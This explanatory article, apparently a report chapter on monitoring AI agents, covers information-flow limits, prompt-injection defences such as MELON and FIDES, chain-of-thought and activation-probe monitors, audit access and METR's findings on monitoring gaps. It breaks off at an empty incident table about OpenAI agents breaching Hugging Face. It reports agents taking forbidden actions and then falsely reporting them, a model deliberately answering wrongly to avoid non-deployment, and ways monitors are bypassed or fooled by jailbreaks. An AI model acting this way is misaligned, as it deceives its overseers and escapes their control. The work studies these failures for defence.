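An agent's behaviour can depend on a secret, just as it can depend on a hidden trigger, and an ordinary reply may then reveal the secret. Suppose the office assistant arranges meetings with outsiders and knows from the user's mail whether somebody is about to buy the company. It proposes three o'clock if a sale is coming and four o'clock if not. An outsider who knows this rule learns the secret from the reply. The reply looks normal because the user is free at both times and the assistant is allowed to propose either.

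Comparing this assistant with two harmless ones shows why a single record cannot reveal the leak:

| Assistant | Reply if a sale is coming | Reply if no sale is coming |
|---|---|---|
| Always proposes three | Three o'clock | Three o'clock |
| Always proposes four | Four o'clock | Four o'clock |
| Leaks the secret | Three o'clock | Four o'clock |

Suppose a monitor records both the secret and the reply for each run, which is more than a mail gateway receives. A rule that judges one record at a time has to accept all four records of the harmless assistants. Those four include both records of the leaking assistant, so the rule also accepts the leak. The leak is a difference between two runs, so no single record of this kind can show it.

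An archive of past replies would help only if the secret had changed during the period it covers and the monitor knew when. If the secret is whether a company is for sale, most companies' status will not have changed often enough to show a pattern.

### What a monitor of one run can enforce

Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), sets out the general limit. He considers monitors that watch the steps of a running program and stop it when the next step would break a policy. Firewalls and an operating system's access checks work this way. Such a monitor can enforce a policy P only if P has the form

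P(S) holds exactly when D(s) holds for every run s in S

where S is the set of all runs the program can produce and D is a test of a single run. D must also reject a bad run after a finite number of steps, and it cannot accept a bad beginning in the hope that later steps will put it right. The policy "send nothing after reading a file" meets these conditions. "The reply does not depend on the secret" doesn't, because whether information flows in one run depends partly on what the program would have done in others.

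A monitor can still enforce a stricter policy that rules out the leak. For example, it could stop the assistant from writing to any outsider once the assistant has read about the sale, but this would also block every harmless reply.

Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, developed a theory of policies that apply to a program's whole set of runs. The best-known example is noninterference, the requirement that changing a secret leaves the public outputs unchanged. One version requires, for all runs t and t′, that

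t[0] ~ t′[0] ⇒ t ≈ t′

where t[0] is the state in which run t starts, ~ means that two states look the same to an outsider, and ≈ means that two whole runs do. The outsider cannot see whether a sale is coming, so the leaking assistant's two runs start alike but end with different replies. That one pair proves the leak. Proving that there is no leak requires an argument about every pair.

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so even a harmless assistant may propose different times on different runs. Clarkson and Schneider also give a version of noninterference for such systems. For any two possible runs, there must be a third with the secret inputs of one and the public events of the other, so any possible reply must be possible whatever the secret is. But an assistant that proposes three o'clock 99 per cent of the time before a sale, and 1 per cent of the time otherwise,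 would pass this test while revealing almost everything about the secret. A test that rules this out must require the replies to have the same probability distribution for both values of the secret.

Blocking some runs can even create a leak. Suppose a harmless assistant picks one of the two times at random, and a monitor blocks "four o'clock" whenever a sale is coming. An outsider who gets the reply "four o'clock" then knows that no sale is coming. Clarkson and Schneider give a similar example of a system that may output 0, 1 or a secret bit. Its possible outputs don't depend on the secret, but restricting it to the runs in which it outputs the secret bit makes them depend on it.

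### If the monitor can read the program

Schneider's limit does not apply to mechanisms that analyse a program's code to work out what it would do in other runs. A monitor with access to the code could, in principle, find that the assistant bases its reply on whether a sale is coming.

Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, in *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (2006), find a limit similar to Rice's theorem for monitors that can read a program and simulate its next steps. In their example, a folder contains a secret file, and the policy requires untrusted programs to behave exactly as they would if the file weren't there. No monitor can enforce this policy for all programs, because deciding whether an arbitrary program behaves identically on two inputs is as hard as deciding whether two arbitrary programs are equivalent.

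The policy is nevertheless easy to enforce by changing the program. Hamlen and colleagues propose rewriting the program so that folder listings leave out the secret file. The program then can't react to the file, and it works as before if it would have ignored the file anyway, so nobody has to determine which it would have done. Analyzing code before it runs can also prevent leaks, if the analysis is allowed to reject some harmless programs.

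An agent's choice between three and four o'clock comes from the model's weights, so analysing the harness's code would not reveal it. The rewriting idea transfers more easily, because a harness could leave all mail about the sale out of the context whenever the assistant writes to an outsider. This works if the harness can recognise such mail and the assistant doesn't need it for the task.

### Did a stranger's text cause the action?

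Indirect prompt injection raises the same question, with untrusted text in place of the secret and an action in place of the public output. If the assistant forwards a file after reading a stranger's email, the log shows that the email came first, but whether the email caused the forwarding depends on what the assistant would have done without it.

As with the origin of a stored note, correctly identifying what influenced an action would not show whether the action was harmful. When the assistant pays a bill that arrived by email, the amount has to come from the email, even if the bill is legitimate. An attacker can also influence the payment without writing an instruction. Kim and colleagues list malicious data injection as a separate attack, in which the outside text only supplies a false value, such as a payment detail.

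Noninterference would forbid the honest payment as well as the dishonest one, so Dongol (2026) proposes a weaker requirement in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*. It compares the agent with a reference agent that carries out the same plan under the same monitor, but whose model never follows instructions in untrusted text. The agent is "relatively secure" if it lets an attacker distinguish between two secrets only when the reference agent would too.

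In one of Dongol's examples, a user lets her assistant send her calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting. An attacker who gets the calendar through an injected instruction gains nothing new, because they could have gotten it by asking for a meeting. If the instruction also makes the assistant send a password reset code, the assistant fails the test, because the attacker could not have gotten the code that way.

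Under this definition, an injection that sends the whole secret to a stranger can still count as relatively secure. This happens if the reference agent tells the stranger whether one guess at the secret is correct, because for any two possible secrets, some guess tells them apart. Dongol offers a stricter version partly for this reason. Both versions need a plan fixed before the agent read any untrusted text. The office assistant chooses its next tool call as it goes, so there is no reference agent to compare it with.

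### Running the agent again

If a leak is a difference between two runs, an operator could look for one by producing the second run. The operator would need control over the agent's inputs and a copy of its starting state, but no view of the model's internal state. A gateway that only reads traffic has neither that control nor the copy.

Devriese and Piessens, in *Noninterference Through Secure Multi-Execution* (2010), run a program once for each level of secrecy. With two levels, the secret copy gets the real data, and the public copy gets a default value in place of each secret. Only the public copy may produce public outputs. If the default is "no sale", the leaking assistant always proposes four o'clock to outsiders, and its reply reveals nothing. Barthe, Crespo and colleagues, in *Secure multi-execution through static program transformation* (2012), describe the method as sound, meaning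 the result always satisfies noninterference, and precise, meaning a program that already satisfied it behaves as before.

The method therefore prevents the leak without detecting it. An operator who wants an alarm could compare the two copies' replies. If the program uses no randomness, any difference means the secret affected the reply. A language model's replies may differ by chance, so detecting a small effect would take many reruns, as in the earlier example of the hijacked agent's attachments. Giving both runs the same random seed removes some of this noise, but changing one sentence in the prompt may still change the wording of a harmless reply.

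The operator also has to replace the secret everywhere. If the context says "no sale" but still includes an email from the buyer's lawyers, the public copy may infer that there is a sale. A secret with many possible values is even harder to test, because two runs compare only two of those values.

Tool calls are also a problem, because if both copies book a meeting room, the company gets two bookings. If only one copy makes the call, the other still needs a result before it can continue. Devriese and Piessens have special rules for inputs and outputs, but many agent tools both return information and change something.

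*MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reruns a language-model agent with the user's request changed and the untrusted text kept, on the reasoning that a hijacked agent follows the injected instruction whatever the user asked for. Before each tool call takes effect, MELON gives the model the tool results collected so far and a neutral request, such as one to summarise them and carry out any instructions they contain. If the model proposes a call similar to one in the real run, MELON raises an alarm and stops the agent.

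The masked run proposes calls but never executes them, so it has no side effects. MELON keeps a list of these proposals because the real agent may finish part of the user's task before it turns to the attacker's. It compares descriptions of the calls by meaning, and for emails it considers only the recipient. It can therefore detect that outside text led to a message, but it doesn't check whether the message contains a secret.

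The tests used AgentDojo's simulated office, banking, travel and chat tasks, with 629 combinations of a user's task and an attack. The table gives results for GPT-4o. The last two columns are averages over four styles of injection.

| Defence | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.4% | 69.1% | 16.1% |
| GPT-4o as judge of the retrieved text | 81.4% | 20.8% | 1.3% |
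| MELON | 68.0% | 58.8% | 0.2% |
| MELON, with the user's request repeated | 76.3% | 68.7% | 0.3% |

The judge stopped the agent whenever it detected a malicious instruction, even if the agent would not have followed it. MELON could let the agent continue in such cases, so it preserved more of the user's work. MELON reduced the success rate of the most effective style of injection from 51 to 1 per cent, but task completion also fell, from 54 to 33 per cent. The masked runs roughly double the cost of calling the model.

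MELON raised a false alarm on 9 of 97 harmless tasks. In all nine, the user had told the agent to carry out instructions from an outside source, such as a to-do list on a website. Zhu and colleagues argue that these tasks are real security risks. But the user wants the outside text to determine the action in these tasks, so detecting its influence cannot distinguish them from attacks.

Zhu and colleagues also examined 66 attacks that MELON missed across three models. In 48 of them, the attacker aimed to change the agent's written answer, for instance to recommend an expensive purchase, but MELON compares only tool calls. In ten more, the real agent reused information that the masked run tried to fetch again, so the calls didn't match.

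MELON would probably miss the planted note about the monthly report too. The assistant sends the report because the user asks for it, and the note only adds a recipient. In the masked run, the user's request is missing, so the assistant has little reason to send anything. MELON assumes that the attacker's text is enough to produce the action, but here the action needs both the note and the request.

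The paper calls the defence "provable" because one version averages many masked runs with different neutral requests. If the average similarity is 0.3 for harmless actions and 0.7 for attacks, 100 masked runs with a threshold of 0.5 would give an error rate below 4 in 10,000. This assumes that errors are independent across runs, which is doubtful when the same model reads the same text each time. It also assumes that attacks score above the threshold on average. That assumption fails for an attack that changes only the written answer, so more runs would make the wrong verdict more certain.

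Zhu and colleagues turned off random sampling as far as the models allowed. MELON looks for matching calls, so chance differences from sampling could hide an attack. They also used fixed styles of injection, so the low success rates don't show how MELON would perform against attackers who adapt to it. Dongol cites a study by Nasr and colleagues in which adaptive attacks bypassed twelve recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection.

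A monitor that compares the contents of messages can also miss a leak through timing. In another of Dongol's examples, the user approves the exact text of a reply, and an injected instruction makes the agent try to send private data just before the reply is due. The monitor blocks this message unless the private data is identical to the approved text, in which case it lets the message through and blocks the planned reply as a duplicate. The attacker receives one message with the same words either way, but it arrives one step earlier if the private data matches the reply. An attacker who can measure this difference learns whether they match.

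### Labels that follow the data

A method that works inside the agent can record possible influence as it happens, without a second run. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that attaches two labels to each piece of data. One label lists who may read the data, and the other records whether it comes from a trusted source. When the agent combines two pieces of data, the result keeps the restrictions of both. For example, if Ann, Bob and Carol may read one document and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a text based on both. A text with even one untrusted source is labelled untrusted, much as in the memory system MemLineage.

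Before each tool call, FIDES checks the labels against two main rules. Untrusted data must not have influenced a call with serious consequences, and every recipient of a message must have permission to read the data that influenced it.

FIDES can't detect which words in the context the model used, so it treats all of them as possible influences. Once the assistant has read about the sale, FIDES labels every reply it writes as secret and would block a proposal of three o'clock to an outsider, even from the harmless assistant that always proposes three. Costa and colleagues mention a more permissive approach by Siddiqui and colleagues that combines labels with a rerun. It identifies the messages that influenced a response and generates the response again from those alone.

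FIDES keeps untrusted text out of the main model's context so that it doesn't have to block nearly everything after the first email. It stores the text in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can then call a tool to send an email's contents to a colleague without reading them. If the task requires understanding the text, a second model without tools reads it and puts its answer in another variable. The main model can also request an answer in a restricted form, such as yes or no, and read that answer directly.

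A yes-or-no answer leaves little room for a malicious instruction, so an operator might let the agent act on it. Limiting an agent's output to yes or no does less to protect secrets. One answer can reveal whether a sale is coming, and 34 could reveal a ten-digit account number.

Costa and colleagues also tested their system on AgentDojo. With GPT-4o and no defence, 152 injections succeeded after they corrected the benchmark's scoring. With FIDES's variables but no label checks, 21 did. With the checks, none did, and the same was true of a basic agent that used the checks without the variables. The variables mainly affect how much work the agent can still do, as the shares of tasks completed without an attack show:

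| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Basic, with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

FIDES with checks completed an average of 50 per cent of tasks across the four kinds of work, compared with 84 per cent for the unprotected agent. Part of this loss came from GPT-4o's mistakes with variables. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68 per cent of travel tasks, up from 41 per cent. Other failures were caused by the rules themselves. In many of the banking tasks, the user asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, and FIDES blocks the resulting payments because the file is untrusted. MELON also had trouble with this kind of request.

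The perfect security score depends on how Costa and colleagues assigned the labels. They marked a field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it, so the labels covered every place where an attack could appear. A company would have to decide which sources to trust without knowing the attacks. The rules also allow some manipulation of content. An instruction in an email could make the second model produce an empty summary, and FIDES might still send that summary to the right person.

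FIDES guarantees explicit secrecy, which is weaker than noninterference. For any fixed sequence of tool calls, the public results don't depend on secret data, but the agent's choice of sequence may depend on it. Suppose two variables hold public texts, one proposing three o'clock and the other four. An assistant that knows about the sale could choose which one to send based on that secret. The chosen text keeps its public label, so it passes the rule about readers, and the outsider learns the secret from the choice. Costa and colleagues accept this gap because full noninterference would prevent almost any public action after the agent had read a secret. Their proof also assumes a model without randomness and doesn't cover leaks through timing or the size of network messages.

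CaMeL, another design of this kind, isolates untrusted content from the component that plans tool calls. Dongol classifies it as an agent in which a trusted planner fixes the steps from the user's request before the agent reads anything untrusted. A stranger's email therefore cannot add a step to the plan. But if a step in the plan uses a second model to check whether the email contains a meeting request, the email can still influence the answer, and so affect which branch of the plan the agent follows.

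## What does inside access add, and what does it still miss?

MELON and FIDES both trace influence without examining what the model computed. A monitor with deeper access can look for the influence directly. In the meeting example, the assistant's reasoning text may mention the sale that led it to propose three o'clock. If it doesn't, the activations that produced the reply may still show that the sale influenced the proposal. An analyst who has the weights can recompute those activations and also search for behaviour that has not yet appeared in any run, such as the backdoors discussed earlier.

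### Reading the reasoning text

Monitoring a model's reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and outputs, according to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025). The claim rests on experiments in *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, which compared monitors with different views of the same agents. One monitor received only the actions (tool calls, their results and the final answer), another only the reasoning text, and a third the whole record. In each case, GPT-5 Thinking read the material and answered a question about what the agent had done.

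In some tests, the question was whether something added to the agent's input, such as a hint that a Stanford professor favoured answer D, had influenced its answer. In others, it was whether the agent had followed one of the few known solutions to a maths or physics problem. The rest used tasks whose outcome reveals misconduct. For example, if a coding task is impossible but the agent's program passes every test, the agent must have cheated.

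The basic score is

true positive rate × (1 − false positive rate)

A monitor that guesses by coin toss scores 0.25, however rare misconduct is. Guan and colleagues describe the results from actions alone as middling. The monitor that read only the reasoning, without tool calls or the final answer, did significantly better. Access to the full record generally gave the best results. Agents that reasoned longer were easier to monitor.

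In one example, the researchers told a model that nobody would deploy it if it showed advanced knowledge of cybersecurity. In its reasoning, the model decided to pick a wrong answer on purpose. This would have looked like an honest mistake to a monitor that received only the answer.

*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) reports the same gap for models that pass their activations through the same layers several times before producing each token. For Ouro-1.4B-Thinking, a small model of this kind, the scores from actions alone also fell on some tasks as the number of passes increased. In several examples, the final answer became shorter and no longer mentioned the cue behind it, while the reasoning still did. The researchers chose these examples as illustrations, so the examples suggest a cause but don't establish it.

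The scores of Guan and colleagues need some care. Nobody can observe whether a hint caused a particular answer, so the tests with hints rely on an estimated minimum. If P₀ is the share of answers that match the hint when the model hasn't seen it, and P₁ the share when it has, the hint must account for at least

(P₁ − P₀) / P₁

of the matching answers. In a worked example, P₀ is 25 per cent and P₁ is 85 per cent, which gives 71 per cent. A monitor that flags that share gets full marks for sensitivity, although the model in the example was actually following the hint in 94 per cent of the matching answers.

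The score also gives missed attacks and false alarms equal weight. A monitor with a true positive rate of 90 per cent and a false positive rate of 10 per cent scores 0.81, and so does one with rates of 82 and 1 per cent. An operator who sees few attacks and a lot of harmless traffic would strongly prefer the second. Guan and colleagues didn't set their monitors to a fixed false positive rate on ordinary traffic, though they expect the rate there to be lower than in their tests.

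### Reasoning that leaves something out

Reasoning text does not record everything a model computes. OpenAI argues that it doesn't need to, because a monitor can follow reasoning that skips a step such as 2 × 2 = 4. This works only if the monitor can supply what is missing. If the assistant's reasoning about meeting times leaves out the sale, the monitor cannot infer it.

An agent's reasoning is more likely to omit misconduct that needs no planning. In one group of tests, the agent's tools failed or essential information was missing, and some agents claimed to have finished the task anyway. Guan and colleagues found cases in which the reasoning contained no sign of the false claim, which an agent can make without planning it first.

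*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) defines the benefit of reading the reasoning as

δ = α(prompt and reasoning) − α(prompt)

where each α is the accuracy of the best possible monitor with that material. The benefit δ can't be negative, because an ideal monitor could ignore the reasoning, and it is zero if the reasoning reveals nothing relevant beyond the prompt. Practical monitors have no such guarantee. In later tests by OpenAI, some harmless runs contained reasoning about shortcuts that the agent had tried and then undone, and the monitor flagged them.

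The benefit also depends on how much the model writes. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stated that the monitorability of GPT-6 Astra "has decreased relative to GPT‑5.6 Sol", its earlier model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results from Guan and colleagues' tests, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the monitor. Astra scored lower than GPT-5.6 Sol when the monitor read only the reasoning and when it read the full record, for most text lengths. Astra scored higher when the monitor read only the actions.

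OpenAI attributes most of the decline to shorter reasoning, which often omits or weakens the evidence a monitor needs. Astra also more often writes little or no reasoning. In several tests, the gap largely closed when OpenAI compared longer stretches of reasoning of similar length, but in others it remained. For example, when a patient's opinion about the diagnosis shifted Astra's answers, Astra justified them in its reasoning on grounds that looked independent of that opinion.

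Part of the improvement in the action-only score is real, because Astra's final answers more often mention a hint or opinion that influenced them. But on the impossible coding tasks, Astra scored higher only because the monitor wrongly flagged more of GPT-5.6 Sol's harmless runs. Monitors that read the reasoning still do substantially better than monitors that see only actions, but reading it adds less for Astra than for GPT-5.6 Sol.

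A model can become harder to monitor without misbehaving more. OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions. Astra reportedly uses a looped architecture, but the experts interviewed for Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture alarms AI safety experts* (2026) worried less about Astra's own reasoning than about later models that might reason in a form no human can read.

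### What activations contain

If a model writes no reasoning, a monitor can still read its activations. With fixed weights W and deterministic computation, the activations h are a function of the weights and the context c:

h = F(W, c)

Two situations that give the model the same context therefore produce the same activations. In the office example, an activation monitor could not tell the planted note from an identically worded one that the user dictated, if the rest of the context matched. Random sampling doesn't change this, because each sampled token becomes part of the context for the next one.

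Every fact about the outside world in a model's activations comes from its context or its weights, but the activations show what the model did with those facts. For example, the context might include fifty emails, of which only the one about a sale affected the time the agent proposed. Reconstructing that computation requires the weights as well as the full context. Fayyazi and colleagues obtained their activations this way, by running each agent's model over the saved text of its own run.

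How much activations help a monitor depends on what it already receives. A mail gateway never sees the agent's context, so activations could let it separate situations that otherwise look the same. If a monitor already reads the full context, adding activations doesn't change the total variation distance between harmful and harmless activity, so the unavoidable part of its error stays the same. Activations can only help such a monitor make better use of the evidence it already has.

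### Forecasting an unauthorised action

Fayyazi and colleagues measured how much this helps, using the matched tasks described earlier, in which one fact decides whether a critical action is allowed. There are 24 kinds, such as exporting data or granting access. In one task, the user wants the monthly cloud bill cut to under $5,000. The agent finds that stopping one group of servers would be enough, then reads that another team has reserved them and nobody may stop them. The tools were simulated, and the agents ran on four open-weight models with roughly 20 to 30 billion parameters. After reading the deciding fact, the agents still took the forbidden action in 2 to 13 per cent of runs, depending on the model.

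An activation probe is a small classifier trained on a model's internal numerical states. This one is linear: it multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results,

f(φ) = wᵀφ + b

where φ is a list of activations, w the list of learned weights and b a constant. The researchers combined probes from five depths of the model.

Such a probe could score well just by recognising risky commands. To prevent this, the researchers included training examples in which the agent took the same critical action in a version of the task that allowed it. They also scored each monitor separately within each model and kind of task, so that a monitor couldn't raise its score by identifying which tasks usually go wrong. They fixed the probes before testing them on new scenarios.

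The table compares the probe with a text classifier trained on the same tasks and with a language model that read the agent's history and reasoning. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Moment | Activation probe | Text classifier | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the agent reads the deciding fact | 0.580 | 0.546 | 0.551 |
| Two actions before the violation | 0.660 | 0.714 | – |
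| One action before the violation | 0.756 | 0.778 | – |
| Before the forbidden call, compared with other actions | 0.985 | 0.916 | 0.928 |
| Before the forbidden call, compared with the same action when allowed | 0.916 | 0.945 | 0.949 |

The language model judged only about a third of the cases in its rows, so its scores are not exactly comparable with the others. On the cases both judged, the probe scored 0.065 higher just after the agent had read the fact. This lead is real but small, and a score of 0.58 is too close to guessing for a useful early alarm.

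As the agent wrote down its plan, the text classifier began to do slightly better than the other two monitors. Just before the call, all three did well. The probe was best at distinguishing violations from other actions, but the text monitors were better at distinguishing violations from permitted uses of the same action, because the permission was written in the context.

At its preset threshold, the probe flagged 84 to 98 per cent of violations and 7 to 14 per cent of allowed critical actions. If 1 critical action in 100 were unauthorised, and the probe flagged 90 per cent of violations and 10 per cent of allowed actions, then out of 10,000 critical actions it would flag 90 of the 100 violations and 990 allowed actions. About one flagged action in twelve would be a violation.

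The study also examined what the agents said afterwards. Some asked permission for an action they had already taken, as if it were still pending, and then reported that they had been unable to carry it out. After such a request, 70 per cent of reports were false, compared with 8 per cent after other violations. False reports were harder to predict from activations than the violations themselves, and the text classifier usually did at least as well as the probe. The probe's clearest advantage over the language model came when agents were instructed to keep permissions out of their reasoning, where it scored 0.81, against 0.65 for the language model and 0.78 for the text classifier.

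Once the agent has made the false report, a monitor can expose it with an ordinary log of tool calls, without a probe. If the log keeps the order of events, it shows that the action succeeded before the agent asked for permission.

### Acting on the forecast

Fayyazi and colleagues then used the probe to intervene in runs restarted from just before the critical call. If the probe raised an alarm, the agent had to rewrite that turn while the software added a fixed pattern to its activations, a technique called steering. The pattern came from comparing turns that started from the same point, some of which broke the rule and some of which didn't.

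Steering a single turn often only postponed the violation. On Gemma-4, 70 per cent of the violations that steering at first prevented happened within the next six turns. The researchers therefore checked every action. In another version, they steered on the first alarm and asked an approver about later ones. The table shows how each version changed the results compared with no intervention.

| Model | Violations when every alarm triggers steering | Violations when later alarms go to an approver | Allowed work completed with the approver |
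|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4 | 68% → 15% | 70% → 9% | 99.5% → 100% |
| gpt-oss | 77% → 63% | 78% → 60% | 93% → 93.5% |
| Muse | 38% → 17% | 35% → 20% | 100% → 99.5% |
| Qwen3.8 | 41% → 5% | 41% → 7% | 95.5% → 95% |

Violations fell for all four models, though only modestly for gpt-oss. The starting rates are high because the runs began at points where the agent had broken the rule before. Steering alone produced most of the reduction, and the approver mainly protected legitimate work. With steering alone, Gemma-4 completed 94 per cent of allowed tasks, compared with 100 per cent without intervention.

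The approver in these runs was a simulated person who applied the correct permission rule for each task, so it had reliable information that the agent's activations didn't supply. In a separate test on recorded requests, the approver was a language model that passed unclear cases to a person, who would have had to review 25 per cent of the requests.

A language model gate that read the agent's reasoning prevented about as many violations at the moment of decision as the probe did, with the same false positive rate. However, the probe took less than a tenth of a second per action and almost no extra computation, while the language model took 33 seconds and between 4 and 64 times the computation of the agent's own turn. An operator could use the probe to screen every action and send only the flagged ones to a slower monitor that reads the text.

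### When a probe finds nothing

The same probe failed on AgentDojo, the prompt-injection benchmark that MELON and FIDES also used. The malicious instructions there carried the user's name, and the agents treated them as the user's own. Fayyazi and colleagues conclude that their probe detects an agent's belief that an action is unauthorised. An agent that mistakes an attacker's instruction for a genuine request has no such belief, so the probe does not flag its actions.

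The researchers refitted the probe on 29 AgentDojo tasks and tested it on 68 others. The attack success rate then fell from 11.7 to 5.7 per cent for Gemma-4 and from 28.5 to 17.5 per cent for gpt-oss, with little or no loss of ordinary work. A company would need labelled examples of the relevant kind of attack to do the same. Within the original benchmark, the probe transferred better, scoring 0.81 on categories of violation missing from its training data.

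Independent work is less favourable to probes. Fayyazi and colleagues cite *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action* (Fomin, David and LeVi, 2026), which reports three negative results for attempts to detect misconduct before an agent acts. As its title indicates, a probe may respond to the agent's circumstances and reveal little about what the agent will do. For instance, an alarm that goes off whenever the assistant reads confidential mail would be of little use if the assistant reads such mail all day.

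Mahran explains why a negative result is weak evidence even when the probe works as designed. A probe can't prove that something is absent if it gives the same reading for internal states that differ in that respect. Suppose a model has two activations and a probe looks only at the first. The states (3, 1) and (3, 5) get the same score, so if the second number encodes the fact of interest, the probe can't detect it. Real models have thousands of activations at each layer, and a linear probe reduces them to one number.

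An experiment in *The Agent Knew* may be a real case of this. It used another probe to read the deciding fact itself from the activations at the moment of the violation. The probe scored 0.94 for Muse, 0.81 for Qwen3.8 and 0.69 for Gemma-4, but only 0.03 for gpt-oss. The low score alone doesn't show whether gpt-oss failed to encode the fact or encoded it in a form the probe couldn't read.

Finding nothing suspicious is even less informative when a model may be deliberately evading the monitor. Some models can keep incriminating content out of their reasoning when told to, and others have learned to evade monitors of their activations.

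### Facts that have not reached the agent

Neither better probes nor fuller reasoning can reveal a fact that the agent hasn't received. The experiments with matched tasks give a precise version of this limit, which Fayyazi and colleagues call the observability bound. Let Cₜ be everything in the agent's context up to step t, and let t_R be the step at which the deciding fact first appears. For every step before t_R, any monitor M that reads the context satisfies

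Pr[M(Cₜ) = alarm | action forbidden] = Pr[M(Cₜ) = alarm | action allowed]

The proof goes step by step. Both versions of the task start with the same instructions and tools, so the agent has the same probability of taking each possible first action. Until the deciding fact appears, the same action returns the same result in both versions. Until then, the contexts therefore have the same distribution in both versions, and so do the activations, which depend only on the context and the weights. The bound accounts for the near-chance scores reported earlier.

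Despite the bound, a monitor can still notice that an agent is about to act without checking whether the action is allowed. But an alarm based on this would go off equally often whether or not the action is allowed. An operator may accept the false alarms if a check is quick. Fayyazi and colleagues conclude that a gate needs a second channel that fetches the fact determining whether the action is allowed before it goes ahead. A program outside the agent can do this if it has access to the relevant records.

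Facts can also change after the agent has learned them. *Epi-Logic* (Wetzk, 2026) considers an agent that learns something correct but acts on it later. Suppose the user dictated the auditor's address in spring, and the company changed auditors in summer without telling the assistant. In autumn, the assistant sends the report to the old address. Its note of the address did come from the user, its reasoning is sound, and its activations show no sign of doubt, because it has no reason to doubt the address. A gateway that checks recipients against the company's current list of contractors would stop the message.

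Wetzk therefore requires at least one source of information that the monitored agent neither produces nor passes on. More communication inside a system can't correct an error that all its parts share. The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments, so it doesn't measure how much such a source would improve detection. Running the monitor on a separate machine isn't enough to meet the requirement, because a monitor that learns about the world only through the agent's summaries would repeat the mistake about the auditor.

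Wetzk points out that an agent can also lose details through compaction, as its harness repeatedly summarises a long conversation. If the user said that a report must stay inside the company and a summary drops that instruction, the agent's later reasoning and activations may show no trace of it. A boundary monitor that kept the original message would still have the instruction.

Such a monitor and an activation probe can complement each other. Mahran shows that adding a monitor improves what the monitors can detect together exactly when it separates two situations that none of the existing ones can tell apart. A contractor list does this for the outdated address, and a probe may do so for an agent that knows it is breaking a rule but doesn't write this down. A second probe at another layer adds nothing if it fails to separate the same situations as the first. The contractor list can also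 be wrong. If nobody removed the old auditor from it, the gateway would let the report through.

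## Who has inside access, and what have recent incidents shown?

A company can combine an activation probe with a list of contractors only if it can read the model's activations, and most companies that use AI agents can't. A company's access depends on whether it built the model, pays to use somebody else's or runs an open-weight one. An outside auditor can read what the developer agrees to show.

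| Party | What it can read | What it usually cannot read |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of the model | Weights, activations, full reasoning text, training data; records of the agents it uses itself | What a customer's tools did; where a customer's notes came from |
| Business using a closed model | Its own harness logs, tool calls and system events; a summary of the reasoning, or none | Weights, activations, raw reasoning text, training data |
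| Business running open weights | Its own harness logs, tool calls and system events; full reasoning text, activations, weights | Training data and other records of how the developer made the model |
| Outside auditor | Whatever the developer provides | Anything outside the agreed scope |

If the office assistant runs on a closed model, the company can label notes with their origin but can't read the model's activations. The developer can, but doesn't know who wrote the notes. With open weights, the company can both label notes and read activations, though it still can't check how the developer trained the model.

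### Levels of audit access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) makes the general case for giving auditors more than black-box access, which only lets them send inputs and read outputs. White-box access adds internals such as weights and activations, so auditors can also fine-tune the model and study how it computes its answers. The paper uses "outside-the-box access" to mean access to the developer's code, training data, documentation and internal test results, which help auditors decide what to test. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* traces the idea of privileged access for auditors to a 2020 proposal by Brundage and colleagues.

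Most outside evaluations have had little more than black-box access. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests advanced models, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. It could query the finished model and a version without guardrails, and it received the raw reasoning text, a guide to setting up the harness and answers to a questionnaire. This access went beyond what a paying customer gets, but it didn't include the model's weights or records of OpenAI's own agents at work. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the published summary.

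Queries to a model cannot show whether the developer's own monitoring works. In an embedded assessment, evaluators work inside the company, with employee-like access to its systems, staff and documents. METR carried out the first one at Anthropic in March 2026.

### Gaps in Anthropic's monitoring

One METR employee spent three weeks testing part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal agents. The monitoring didn't cover traffic from outside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Because of a bug, it also missed every call made by sub-agents, the helpers that an agent starts for parts of a task. Changing one setting could also make an agent's traffic look as if it came from somewhere else, so that it was much less likely to be monitored. METR described this flaw as "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

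Anthropic could have made all of this activity visible by sending the sub-agents' calls to a monitor, but it hadn't connected one. Reading activations wouldn't have helped either unless someone had connected a probe to the sub-agents.

METR also found that basic jailbreaks, texts written to make a model ignore its instructions, reliably fooled the monitors, even when METR had warned them about the attack. The monitors in those tests had the evidence but misjudged it, so monitoring more of the agents' activity would not have been enough.

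These findings show the value of access to the live system. They come from deliberate tests and are not evidence that any Anthropic agent had exploited the gaps. METR published some of them in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, under agreements that gave the participating companies no right to approve it. METR's list of publications says that in October one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities there too.

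### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while working on difficult cybersecurity tests. Raftari (2026), in *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance*, reconstructs the events from the two companies' reports:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
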